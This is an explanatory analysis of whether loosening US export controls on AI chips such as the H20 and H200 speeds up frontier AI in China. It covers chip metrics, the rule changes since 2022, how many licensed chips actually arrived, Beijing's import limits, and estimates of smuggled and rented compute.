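# Does loosening export controls on AI chips speed up frontier AI in the restricted country?

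## The rules, the chips and the question

An export control on a chip requires the seller to get a government licence before shipping it to certain countries. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the processors that train and run the most capable AI models. China is the main target, and the US government has changed the rules often, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening them. Whether loosening them lets Chinese developers build better models sooner depends on what the chips do, which chips the rules allow, and what "sooner" means.

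### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and running one mostly means multiplying tables of numbers together. A graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for video games, does thousands of these multiplications at once. That made GPUs from the American company Nvidia the standard accelerators (processors that handle AI arithmetic).

Developers need accelerators for training and inference. In training, they run huge amounts of data through the model and adjust its weights slightly after each batch. In inference, they run the finished model to answer requests, without changing the weights. Inference continues after training ends, for as long as people use the model, and grows with the number of users. The two now overlap somewhat, because developers train models partly on answers that the models generate, and generating those answers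 is inference.

Training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability of its time, takes far more arithmetic than one chip can supply. Nvidia's H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, a single H100 would need roughly 3,200 years for a training run of 10^26 operations, which is about the right size for a recent frontier model. Twenty thousand H100s could do it in two months at full speed, but would take longer in practice because no cluster runs at its peak. The chips must exchange results constantly, because each one holds part of the model or works through part of the data, and all of them have to combine their adjustments before the next step begins. Slow connections leave fast chips idle, which is why the first American rule limited the speed of a chip's connections as well as its arithmetic.

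### How to compare them

US rules measure arithmetic speed by total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

MAC_TOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula includes a 2 because each step counts as two operations, and b is the length in bits of the numbers in the calculation. Including b makes scores at different precisions comparable, so a chip that works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers gets the same score at both precisions. Where the scores differ, the rule uses the highest.

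To add up a country's chips, researchers mostly use the H100-equivalent (H100e), a chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100. In the table below, the TPP figures for the H100, H200, MI325X and B200 come from The National Law Review (2026). Most of the H100e values follow from the totals in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which the newsletter ChinaTalk tries to count every accelerator available to China. The TPP figures for the A100 and H20 are scaled from their H100e values, and the MI325X's H100e is scaled from its TPP.

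| Chip | TPP | H100e | Place in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | 0.15 | Nvidia's design for China after October 2023 |
| Nvidia A100 | about 5,000 | 0.32 | On open sale to China until October 2022 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | – | 0.77 | The leading Chinese-made accelerator |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 15,832 | 1 | The H200 is the subject of the January 2026 rule |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 1.3 | Rough counterpart of the H200 from a second American maker |
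| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 to 2.5 | From the newer Blackwell generation, which China may not buy |

Both units leave out memory. To produce each word of an answer, an accelerator has to read the model's weights from its memory, and for much of inference this takes longer than the arithmetic. Speed then depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. Advanced accelerators get their bandwidth from stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The units can therefore greatly understate how useful a chip is for inference. Nvidia's H20 has slow arithmetic but high bandwidth, and ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than an H100 at serving users. Yet the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China probably bought add up to only about 224,000 H100e. The distortion is likely to grow, because Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre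 chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory bandwidth has doubled only about every 3.3 years.

### The rules since 2022

- October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), or BIS, the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department, published a rule that required a licence for any chip sold to China with both a TPP of 4,800 or more and connections of 600 gigabytes a second or more.
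- October 2023: BIS tightened the thresholds so that they also covered the slightly weakened chips Nvidia had designed for China, and extended the controls to chips shipped to third countries for companies with headquarters in China.
- April to July 2025: the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 and then, three months later, told Nvidia that it could resume them, as Becher (2025) recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
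- January 2026: with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency dropped its presumption that it would refuse licences for the H200 and similar or weaker chips, and began to review applications case by case.
- November 2026: a rule that took effect on the 19th, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies.

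The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme, had little effect of its own because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded most of it with the November 2026 rule.

Nvidia designed chips to fit under each threshold. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that exceeded both limits, so the company cut the connection speed of the A100 and H100, left their AI arithmetic essentially intact, and sold them to China as the A800 and H800. When BIS restricted those chips a year later, Nvidia brought out the H20. Del Sozzo and colleagues express the effect as a ratio, dividing the TPP of Nvidia's fastest chip, the B300, by that of the fastest chip it may export. The ratio would be 3.54 under the 2022 thresholds. It was 23.6 under those of January 2025, when the H20 was the best exportable chip, and the H200 decision brought it back to 3.54.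 The two figures match because the H800 and the H200 have the same peak arithmetic speed. The ratio compares single chips and doesn't measure how many China gets. Del Sozzo and colleagues also assume that nobody smuggles chips and that no other country makes a comparable one.

President Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on the day the remote-access rule took effect. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported promises of cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, and said China's threat of countermeasures remained open. The next day Trump said that he wanted only "older chips" sold to China and could accept no sales at all, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). *Bahas Peluang Ekspor Cip ke Tiongkok* (2026), an Indonesian report citing Reuters, says he also told Fox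 News that he might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, once Nvidia had something newer.

Since then most of the pressure in Washington has been towards tighter control. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that Nvidia had announced its own limits on the types and quantities of chips it exports, and wider use of a tool that verifies where chips are. On 3 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the committee has authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. As of 1 December, The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026)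 still listed the H200 among the chips that American firms were approved to sell to Chinese buyers.

### Three meanings of "speeding up"

People who say that chip sales would speed up Chinese AI may mean any of three things. Chinese progress could speed up, so that the best Chinese model improves more in a year than it otherwise would. China could lag the United States by fewer months, counting from when the best American model was as capable as the best Chinese model is now. Or deployment could widen, with more people and firms using existing models.

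A small invented example shows how they differ. Country A has a model that scores 100 on a capability test, and restricted country B has one that scores 94. Both gain one point a month, so B is six months behind. The table shows where they might stand a year later.

| | A's score | B's score | B's gain in the year | B's lag | Users B can serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls stay | 112 | 106 | 12 | 6 months | 10 million |
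| A sells chips, B serves users with them | 112 | 106 | 12 | 6 months | 30 million |
| A sells chips, B trains with them | 112 | 109 | 15 | 3 months | 10 million |
| A sells chips its own developers wanted, B serves users with them | 109 | 106 | 12 | 4 months | 30 million |

The same policy triples deployment in one row and leaves it unchanged in another. In the last row, B's lag falls by two months because the sales slowed A down, although B's models are no better than they would have been. That case is less artificial than it looks, because accelerators and their memory are in short supply and the January 2026 rule attaches supply requirements to H200 licences, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) notes. Pace is the meaning closest to the question of whether frontier AI in the restricted country speeds up. Lag is easier to observe, so much of the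 public argument is about lag even when the speaker has pace in mind.

### A comparison with a world nobody observes

Saying that looser rules sped up Chinese AI means comparing what happened with what would have happened under tighter rules. That second outcome, the counterfactual, can't be observed, and comparing the gap before and after a rule change can give the wrong answer. Suppose that B buys chips, trains with them and reaches 109, while A has an excellent year for unrelated reasons and reaches 118. A passed 109 six months earlier, so the measured lag is still six months, and an observer might conclude that the sales did nothing. But without the chips B would have reached 106, a level A passed eight months earlier, so the sales made the lag two months shorter than it would have been.

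The timing of the rules makes their effect even harder to measure. Governments loosen controls partly in response to the restricted country's progress. Trump defended sales on 20 November by saying that "China makes chips too" and would make more if America refused to sell. If officials loosen controls when Chinese chips are improving, Chinese AI may well advance faster afterwards even if the imports contributed nothing. The changes also come too close together to separate their effects. The halt on the H20 lasted about three months, less time than a developer needs to plan a large cluster, build it and train a model on it.

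A more workable approach is to follow the chips and ask how many get through each stage. A licence permits a sale but doesn't guarantee it, so the number of chips licensed is an upper limit on the number that arrive. American firms have approval to sell about 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, according to The Korea Times, but a buyer can decline, a supplier can run short, and Beijing can block the import or attach conditions to it.

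The chips that arrive may replace others. Chinese developers already get computing power from Huawei and smaller domestic makers, from smugglers and from rented data centres abroad. If 60,000 H200s reach China and their buyers cancel orders for domestic chips totalling 20,000 H100e, the net addition is 40,000 H100e, and a third of the shipment is displacement. Displacement could be close to zero if every supplier is already selling all it can make, and large if buyers have a real choice. Only the net addition can raise capability, and the size of the gain depends on whether developers use it for training, experiments or serving users, and on how many months of progress a given increase in compute produces.

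### Two years and ten

The answer may also depend on the time horizon. Domestic chip supply is hard to change within about two years because new factories and memory plants take longer than that to build, whereas imported accelerators can be in use within months of delivery. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, says that H200 sales help Chinese firms make up for a shortage of compute in the short term. This is an informed judgement based on discussions in an expert working group, not a measurement.

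The imported chips themselves hardly matter over ten years. If arithmetic speed keeps doubling every 1.43 years, the best accelerator of 2036 will be more than a hundred times as fast as the best of 2026, and an H200 will be obsolete. The effect on Chinese industry could last longer, but experts disagree about what that effect is. Huang argues that American sales keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology, while bans push Chinese chipmakers to improve. If he is right, loosening controls could speed up Chinese AI over two years but slow it over ten. The Institute for Security and Technology sees no sign that the H200 policy is altering China's drive to build its own chips. If the policy indeed has no such effect, China would get the early gain without the later slowdown.

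Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that controls achieve much in the long run. They cite Britain's attempt to keep textile machinery from its rivals during the first industrial revolution, which failed to stop the machines from spreading to the United States and continental Europe. The example is good evidence that technology eventually spreads, but weaker evidence about how quickly, because a control that delayed a rival by ten years and then failed would still count as a failure in that history, even though ten years is a very long time in AI.

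## How many licensed chips reach China

At times, only a small fraction of the chips that American law allowed has reached China. Since October 2022, Chinese companies have been able to legally buy several strong Nvidia chips: the A800 and H800 until October 2023, the H20 until April 2025 and again from that summer, and the H200 in 2026. The table compares each chip's peak arithmetic performance, in TPP, with that of the best Nvidia chip then on sale elsewhere.

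| Period | Chip | Share of the best chip's speed | Volume | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until October 2023 | H800 | 100% of the H100 | Uncertain | BIS tightened its thresholds |
| Until April 2025 | H20 | 15% of the H100, later 7% of the B200 | About 1.5 million chips (224,000 H100e) | Washington stopped sales |
| From summer 2025 | H20 | 4% of the B300 | $50 million to $60 million | Beijing told companies not to buy |
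| January to November 2026 | H200 | 28% of the B300 | Probably no more than 120,000 chips (120,000 H100e) | Nvidia stopped shipping |

### From the H800 to the H20

The H800 differed from the H100 mainly in its slower connections to other chips. The H100's run at 900 gigabytes a second, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), and the H800's had to stay below 600. That made the H800 somewhat worse for training on large clusters, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained well-known models on it. How many A800s and H800s China bought is uncertain, which is unfortunate because this was the last period in which Chinese companies could legally buy chips that matched the world's best in arithmetic speed.

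Chinese companies bought the H20 in bulk even though it computes slowly. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that about a million Nvidia GPUs legally reached China in 2024. They say most were H800s and H20s, but BIS had restricted the H800 by then, so H20s probably made up most of the total. Even that many chips added only moderately to the computing power China could use for training.

In the quarter when the Trump administration stopped H20 sales, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of the chips and could not ship another $2.5 billion, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's Hopper GPUs are now dead to the Chinese market*. The company expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. It took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments, according to NZ Herald's *Why Nvidia's dominance faces new challenges despite strong earnings*. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said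 the company could not weaken its Hopper chips any further to comply. The Hopper generation includes the H100, H200, H800 and H20.

The administration changed its mind in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that a few Chinese customers had licences by late August, but that Nvidia had recorded no H20 sales to China for the quarter that had just ended. The administration also wanted 15% of the revenue and had not yet published a regulation to collect it. According to VectorShift, a site that summarises earnings calls, Nvidia still thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if the political problems eased. It sold about $50 million worth, and VectorShift lists geopolitics and stronger competition in China among the reasons that large orders "never materialized".

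The loosening of July 2025 brought almost no chips to China. Chinese customers wanted about $7 billion of H20s in the quarter of the ban, but after the reversal they bought less than 1% of that in a quarter. The chip was the same, and Washington permitted sales both before the ban and after the reversal. The main change was in the Chinese government's position. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible "backdoors" (hidden features that would let an outsider spy on a chip or control it), according to the timeline in Caixin's *U.S. Eases Restrictions on Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *英伟达披露过去一个季度向中国出售少量H200晶片* reports that the government then told companies not to buy the H20. Competition from Chinese chips probably explains part of the drop as well, since the H20 was ageing.

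### What the January 2026 rule allowed

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which is about six times as fast as the H20. BIS wrote the policy into a rule in January. In *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), BIS under secretary Jeffrey Kessler defended the sales as a way to "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, provided they were already on sale in the United States. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, less than half a percent below the limit.

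The main limit on volume caps an exporter's shipments of a product to China at half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States, measured in total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security counts the American shipments from the product's launch to the date of the licence application, so the allowance does not renew each year. By 2025, American buyers had mostly moved on from the H200 to newer chips, so the H200 total had almost stopped growing and China's allotment was nearly fixed.

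Exporters must also certify that the sales won't delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for American users. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, doubts that anyone could honestly certify this, because the H200 needs the same manufacturing process and advanced packaging as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold out for 2026. The objection is weaker for chips Nvidia already had in stock than for newly made ones. ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, citing Reuters, put that stock at about 700,000 H200s.

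TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but exporters can't easily ship it directly to China. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences for shipments to China from outside the United States. An exporter therefore has to bring the chips to the United States, where the government collects a 25% import duty and an independent American laboratory checks a sample from each batch against the stated specifications. Trump proclaimed the duty the day after BIS issued the rule. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and CNAS suggests that routing the chips through the United States may be a way round that ban.

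The remaining conditions require the exporter to confirm that the chips aren't for military use, describe how the buyer screens its own customers, and name the companies in China and six other countries that will rent the chips remotely. CNAS considers these conditions almost impossible to enforce once the chips are in China. Washington approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*. Each could buy up to 100,000 H200s, according to iFeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), a weak source because it is a user-submitted news item. At that limit, the ten companies could buy a million chips in total, not far above the roughly 880,000 that American firms had approval to sell.

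### What arrived

In December 2025, Nvidia told Chinese clients that it hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), which cited Reuters. ServerNews reported that Chinese technology companies had ordered more than 2 million, at about $27,000 each. A module of eight H200s cost about 1.5 million yuan, compared with 1.2 million for eight H20s, so a buyer got roughly six times the performance for 25% more money.

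By May Nvidia had sold none. UDN's *輝達重返大陸AI晶片市場 賣出頭一批H200占資料中心營收不到1%* reports that Trump, after visiting Beijing that month, said Xi had not agreed to the purchases because Xi wanted to build up China's own chipmakers. In July Kessler called the number sold negligible. Lianhe Zaobao, citing the Financial Times, reports that the first sizeable deliveries came that summer, when ByteDance and Tencent each received permission for about 10,000 chips.

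Nvidia doesn't say how many H200s it has sold to China, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue. NVIDIA (2026) reported that revenue as $89.0 billion, so the sales came to less than $890 million, or fewer than 33,000 chips at $27,000 each. In the quarter to 25 October, it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products. At the same price that would be about 89,000 H200s, although Financial Express (2026) notes that Nvidia didn't give the H200's share of the $2.4 billion. The two quarters total about 120,000 chips, not counting AMD's sales. The total would be higher if Nvidia gave discounts, and lower if some of the revenue came from other products or from chips that never entered the mainland.

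Press reports suggest a similar number. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by early November. If all ten approved buyers had received that many, the total would be about 100,000. Even 120,000 H200s would provide only about half as much computing power as the H20s that China bought before April 2025. The tighter rules of 2024 therefore let more computing power into China than the looser rules of 2026 did.

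CNA also reported, citing two unnamed people, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, the chips would be worth about $16 billion, roughly five times what Nvidia reported selling to China in the two quarters combined. Nvidia or a distributor may still own the chips, in which case Nvidia would record the sale on delivery. Nvidia may also have booked the revenue under another country, or the sources may have overstated the number. The report is good evidence that chips were held up in Hong Kong, but the exact number is doubtful.

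Prices also suggest that few licensed chips were arriving. One of CNA's sources said that by the end of October sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. If licensed chips had been arriving in large numbers, the unofficial price should have fallen towards the official one. Rising demand for AI services may also have pushed the price up, but the increase makes it very unlikely that Chinese companies had simply lost interest in the H200.

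Nvidia stopped the sales on 17 November. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, told analysts that "we are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before, and the new restrictions on remote access had come out on 16 November. An analyst in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* thought Nvidia wanted to reassure regulators. The sales made up only about 2% of its revenue. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that China had largely refused delivery even before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*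 (2026).

### Why Beijing limited chips that its companies wanted

For ByteDance or Alibaba, an H200 is better and more convenient than any chip on the domestic market, in large part because of its software. Nvidia's programming tools have had more than fifteen years of refinement, whereas developers often find Huawei's unstable and poorly documented, according to Blablová and Rahman. A company that buys Huawei chips has to deal with these problems itself, while the benefit of a stronger Chinese chip industry goes largely to others. Without limits, most companies would probably buy Nvidia and hope that their competitors supported Huawei. The government can use import limits to stop them from all doing this at once.

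In December 2025 two Chinese ministries asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed and discussed making imports depend on purchases of Chinese accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The Institute for Security and Technology mentions a reported ratio of 70 to 30 and relates it to "dual circulation", a Chinese economic strategy that includes reducing reliance on American technology. One American argument for the sales is that they keep Chinese buyers dependent on Nvidia, and if that dependence gives Washington influence, Beijing has a reason to avoid it.

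Beijing also had recent reason to distrust the supply of Nvidia chips, because Washington had allowed H20 sales, stopped them and allowed them again within about three months. A company that built its data centres and software around Nvidia chips could lose its supplier at short notice, and switching would be expensive. The licence conditions may have added to the distrust, because they require Chinese buyers to reveal who uses their computing power. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that such conditions raise a country's counterintelligence concerns and can push it towards its own chips.

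Beijing restricted H200 imports through informal guidance and never published a formal ban. According to CNAS, customs officials reportedly told import agents in January that H200s could not enter, while the government told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary". Beijing can easily loosen or tighten informal guidance from month to month, and CNAS notes that this approach also preserved its bargaining power before a planned summit with Trump.

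When the Chinese government allowed chip imports, it tried to direct them to training, where China's own chips were weakest. CNA cites a July report by The Information that officials would allow limited purchases for training and wanted companies to run their finished models mainly on Chinese processors. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. This rationing could make each imported chip matter more for frontier models than an average chip does, because a smaller share of the imports would go to serving users. The quantities per company were still small. Even at full speed, 10,000 H200s would take nearly four months to complete one frontier-scale training run.

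### How the forecasts fared

CNAS estimated in January 2026 how many chips the new cap would allow. It began with an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips, and judged that about 2 million of them were H200s. It then assumed that 85% of those had gone to American users:

2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

Including AMD's MI325X, the total was almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice the 390,000 that CNAS expected Chinese factories to make that year. If the US government also licensed the H100 and every other chip the rule newly covered, the total could reach 2.3 million.

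The CNAS estimate was a very good guide to what Washington would allow, since American firms got approval to sell about 880,000 chips. It was a poor guide to how many would arrive. That number, around 120,000, is less than a seventh of the allowance and about a third of the expected domestic output. People who quoted the CNAS estimate as the amount of computing power China was about to gain were treating an upper limit as a forecast. CNAS itself did not claim that the whole allowance would be delivered, and it described Beijing's response as inconsistent.

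Erich Grunewald, an AI policy researcher, forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected legally imported H200s to supply about 60% of it and Huawei's own production about 25%. A B300 is worth about 2.5 H200s according to Blablová and Rahman's figures for 16-bit arithmetic, so his central estimate implies roughly 480,000 legally imported H200s, about four times as many as arrived.

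If Grunewald was right about all the other sources, H200s supplied around 28% of China's new computing power in 2026, less than half the share he expected. China's total new computing power would then equal that of about 177,000 B300s, which is within his range but near the bottom. The total would fall below his range if domestic or smuggled supply was also well short of his estimates.

Neither forecast covers the weaker products that Nvidia can sell under the export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards with a total list price above $35 billion, according to CNA. That is about ten times the value of the licensed Hopper sales. The cards may not all arrive, since orders for more than 2 million H200s led to few deliveries. But if they do, China could gain a lot of American computing power without any further loosening of the rules.

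### Four limits on deliveries

Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s, Nvidia could supply at least 700,000, Washington licensed about 880,000, and Beijing would reportedly let in fewer than 200,000. Beijing's limit was by far the lowest, so Washington could have doubled the number of licences without any more chips arriving. Looser American controls raise legal sales only when demand, supply and Beijing's limit all leave room for more. An American ban can cut legal sales whatever the other limits are, as happened in April 2025, when Washington stopped the H20 and legal deliveries ended.

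This limits what anyone can learn from Chinese models released in 2026. If they improved no faster than those of 2025, that would not show that extra chips make little difference, because few extra chips came. Drug trials have the same problem when most patients in the treatment group never take the drug. The trial then measures the effect of prescribing the drug, which can be close to zero even if the drug works well. Almost all the H200s also arrived after May, leaving developers only a few months to install them, train on them and release a model. If Chinese models did improve faster, the H200s could hardly have been the main cause.

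This loosening added few chips, partly because Beijing refused them, so it probably had little effect on Chinese AI in 2026. That conclusion doesn't apply to a year in which Beijing allows the imports, which it could do quickly. Nvidia's halt stops new shipments but may not affect chips already in Hong Kong. If the reported stockpile is real and Beijing released it, China would receive about five times as many H200s as it has so far in 2026.

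## Smuggled chips and rented computing power

Few licensed H200s reached China in 2026, but Chinese developers also use smuggled chips and rent computing power from data centres abroad. Licensed chips can replace both, so loosening export controls may add less computing power than the chips sold provide, and tightening them may remove less than the blocked chips would have provided.

### How much a licensed chip adds

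Suppose Washington refuses all licences, and Chinese developers smuggle 60,000 H100e a year and rent another 100,000 H100e abroad. Washington then licenses 100,000 H200s, and all of them arrive. In response, the developers halve their smuggling and cut their rentals by a fifth.

| | Licensed | Smuggled | Rented | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences refused | 0 | 60,000 | 100,000 | 160,000 |
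| Licences granted | 100,000 | 30,000 | 80,000 | 210,000 |

The sales come to 100,000 H100e, but China gains only 50,000 because Chinese companies smuggle or rent 50,000 fewer. If Washington later withdrew the licences and buyers went back to their old suppliers, China would lose only 50,000. The chips that Chinese companies no longer smuggle or rent go to someone else. If American developers get them, the sales speed up AI development in both countries, and the lag between them shrinks by less than China's gain would suggest.

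The real displacement is probably less than half while chips are scarce. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Companies that pay this much usually want more chips than they can get, and would add licensed ones to their other supplies. The H200 is also a poor replacement for what smugglers and foreign data centres offer. In mid-2025 the Financial Times found that the most sought-after chip on China's grey market was the B200, a Blackwell chip with more than twice the H200's arithmetic speed. Licensing Blackwell chips would displace much more smuggling and renting than licensing H200s.

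The H20 ban of April to July 2025 gives some evidence on the effect of tightening controls. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips during those months, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100e. Nvidia had expected the ban to cost it about $8 billion of H20 sales in a single quarter, or roughly 98,000 H100e at the average price implied by Epoch AI's figures. Even if the ban prompted all of the reported smuggling, it replaced less than half of the lost computing power. The share would be lower if some of the smuggling would have happened anyway, and higher if the newspaper missed a lot of it. Demand for smuggled chips also seemed to fall when Washington lifted the ban, as one would expect if buyers treat smuggled and legal chips as partial substitutes.

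### How many chips smugglers brought in

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the AI computing power in China at that date. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would account for most of it.

The estimate combines two calculations, one of which tracks chips as they leave legitimate supply chains. For this calculation, Epoch AI added up the cases that indictments and press investigations described in 2024 and 2025, which involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. It then lowered the total to account for claims that may be false or exaggerated, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

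The estimate of how many chips were smuggled depends most on the assumed detection rate. If half of the alleged 282,000 H100e (141,000) reached China and investigators find a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 564,000. The total is 1.4 million if they find a tenth, and 176,000 if they find 80%. Epoch AI's simulation, which treats each case separately, gives very similar results, with a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI bases its central guess of about 25% for the detection rate partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

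Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total. US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, although they explicitly allege only that $510 million of it reached China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unexplained. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. Most of the allegations on the list were still unproven in court when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026.

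The other calculation starts from the grey market inside China, where selling such chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024 it assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers, and generally that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It then added an allowance for companies that import chips without a dealer. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

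Epoch AI then averaged random draws from the two distributions, giving more weight to the first. Averaging narrows the interval because a high draw from one distribution is often averaged with a low draw from the other. This narrowing is justified if the errors in the two calculations are unrelated, but the calculations share some cases and rely on the same few newspapers, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

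Earlier estimates are only somewhat lower. CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk extended that work and arrived at 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reached a higher total mainly by assuming that smugglers carried more of the newest chips. The three estimates are not very independent of one another, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its grey-market calculation from the same CNAS work.

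Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Chinese importers have little reason to hide such goods from their own customs service. If the whole $3.2 billion difference were smuggled AI servers, it would equal roughly 180,000 H100e at the prices in the Supermicro case, a little over a quarter of the median estimate. Trade records can also disagree for reasons other than smuggling, such as goods passing through a third port. The mismatch therefore supports the view that smuggling was large, but it doesn't show whether the total was 300,000 or a million.

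Smuggling seems to have grown quickly. Epoch AI's median estimates are 159,000 H100 equivalents for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025. The 2025 figure is about four times the computing power of all the H200s that Nvidia appears to have sold to China under licence in 2026. Smuggling may have fallen since then, because investigators have broken up several large operations. If it fell by even a quarter, China lost about as much computing power from smuggling as it gained from the H200 licences, but a count of legal sales alone would show only the gain.

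### Renting chips abroad

The rental business grew out of an ambiguity in the October 2023 rule. The rule didn't specify whether chips a Chinese company only rented counted as exports "for an entity" in China, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. BIS had also advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced chips.

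Renting probably displaced some smuggling, because a data-centre owner who could apparently serve Chinese customers legally from Malaysia had less reason to risk sending the hardware to China. It probably also displaced some demand for licensed H200s, because a company could rent Blackwells abroad instead. One customer's rentals can be large. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* cites a Wall Street Journal report on 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance's use. They would provide about 86,000 H100e, more than two-thirds of what all the licensed H200s of 2026 added.

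Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent in total. One estimate, of uncertain origin, is between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The top of that range looks far too high. Epoch AI calculates that 660,000 H100e was about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That implies a world total of about 22 million, and Chinese companies would have been renting about two-fifths of it if the 9 million figure were right.

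Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. At a quarter of the total, rented computing power would equal a third of what the chips inside China provide. If those chips now provide 2 million to 2.5 million H100e, the rented part would be around 670,000 to 830,000 H100e. That is close to the bottom of the range of circulating estimates and about as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling.

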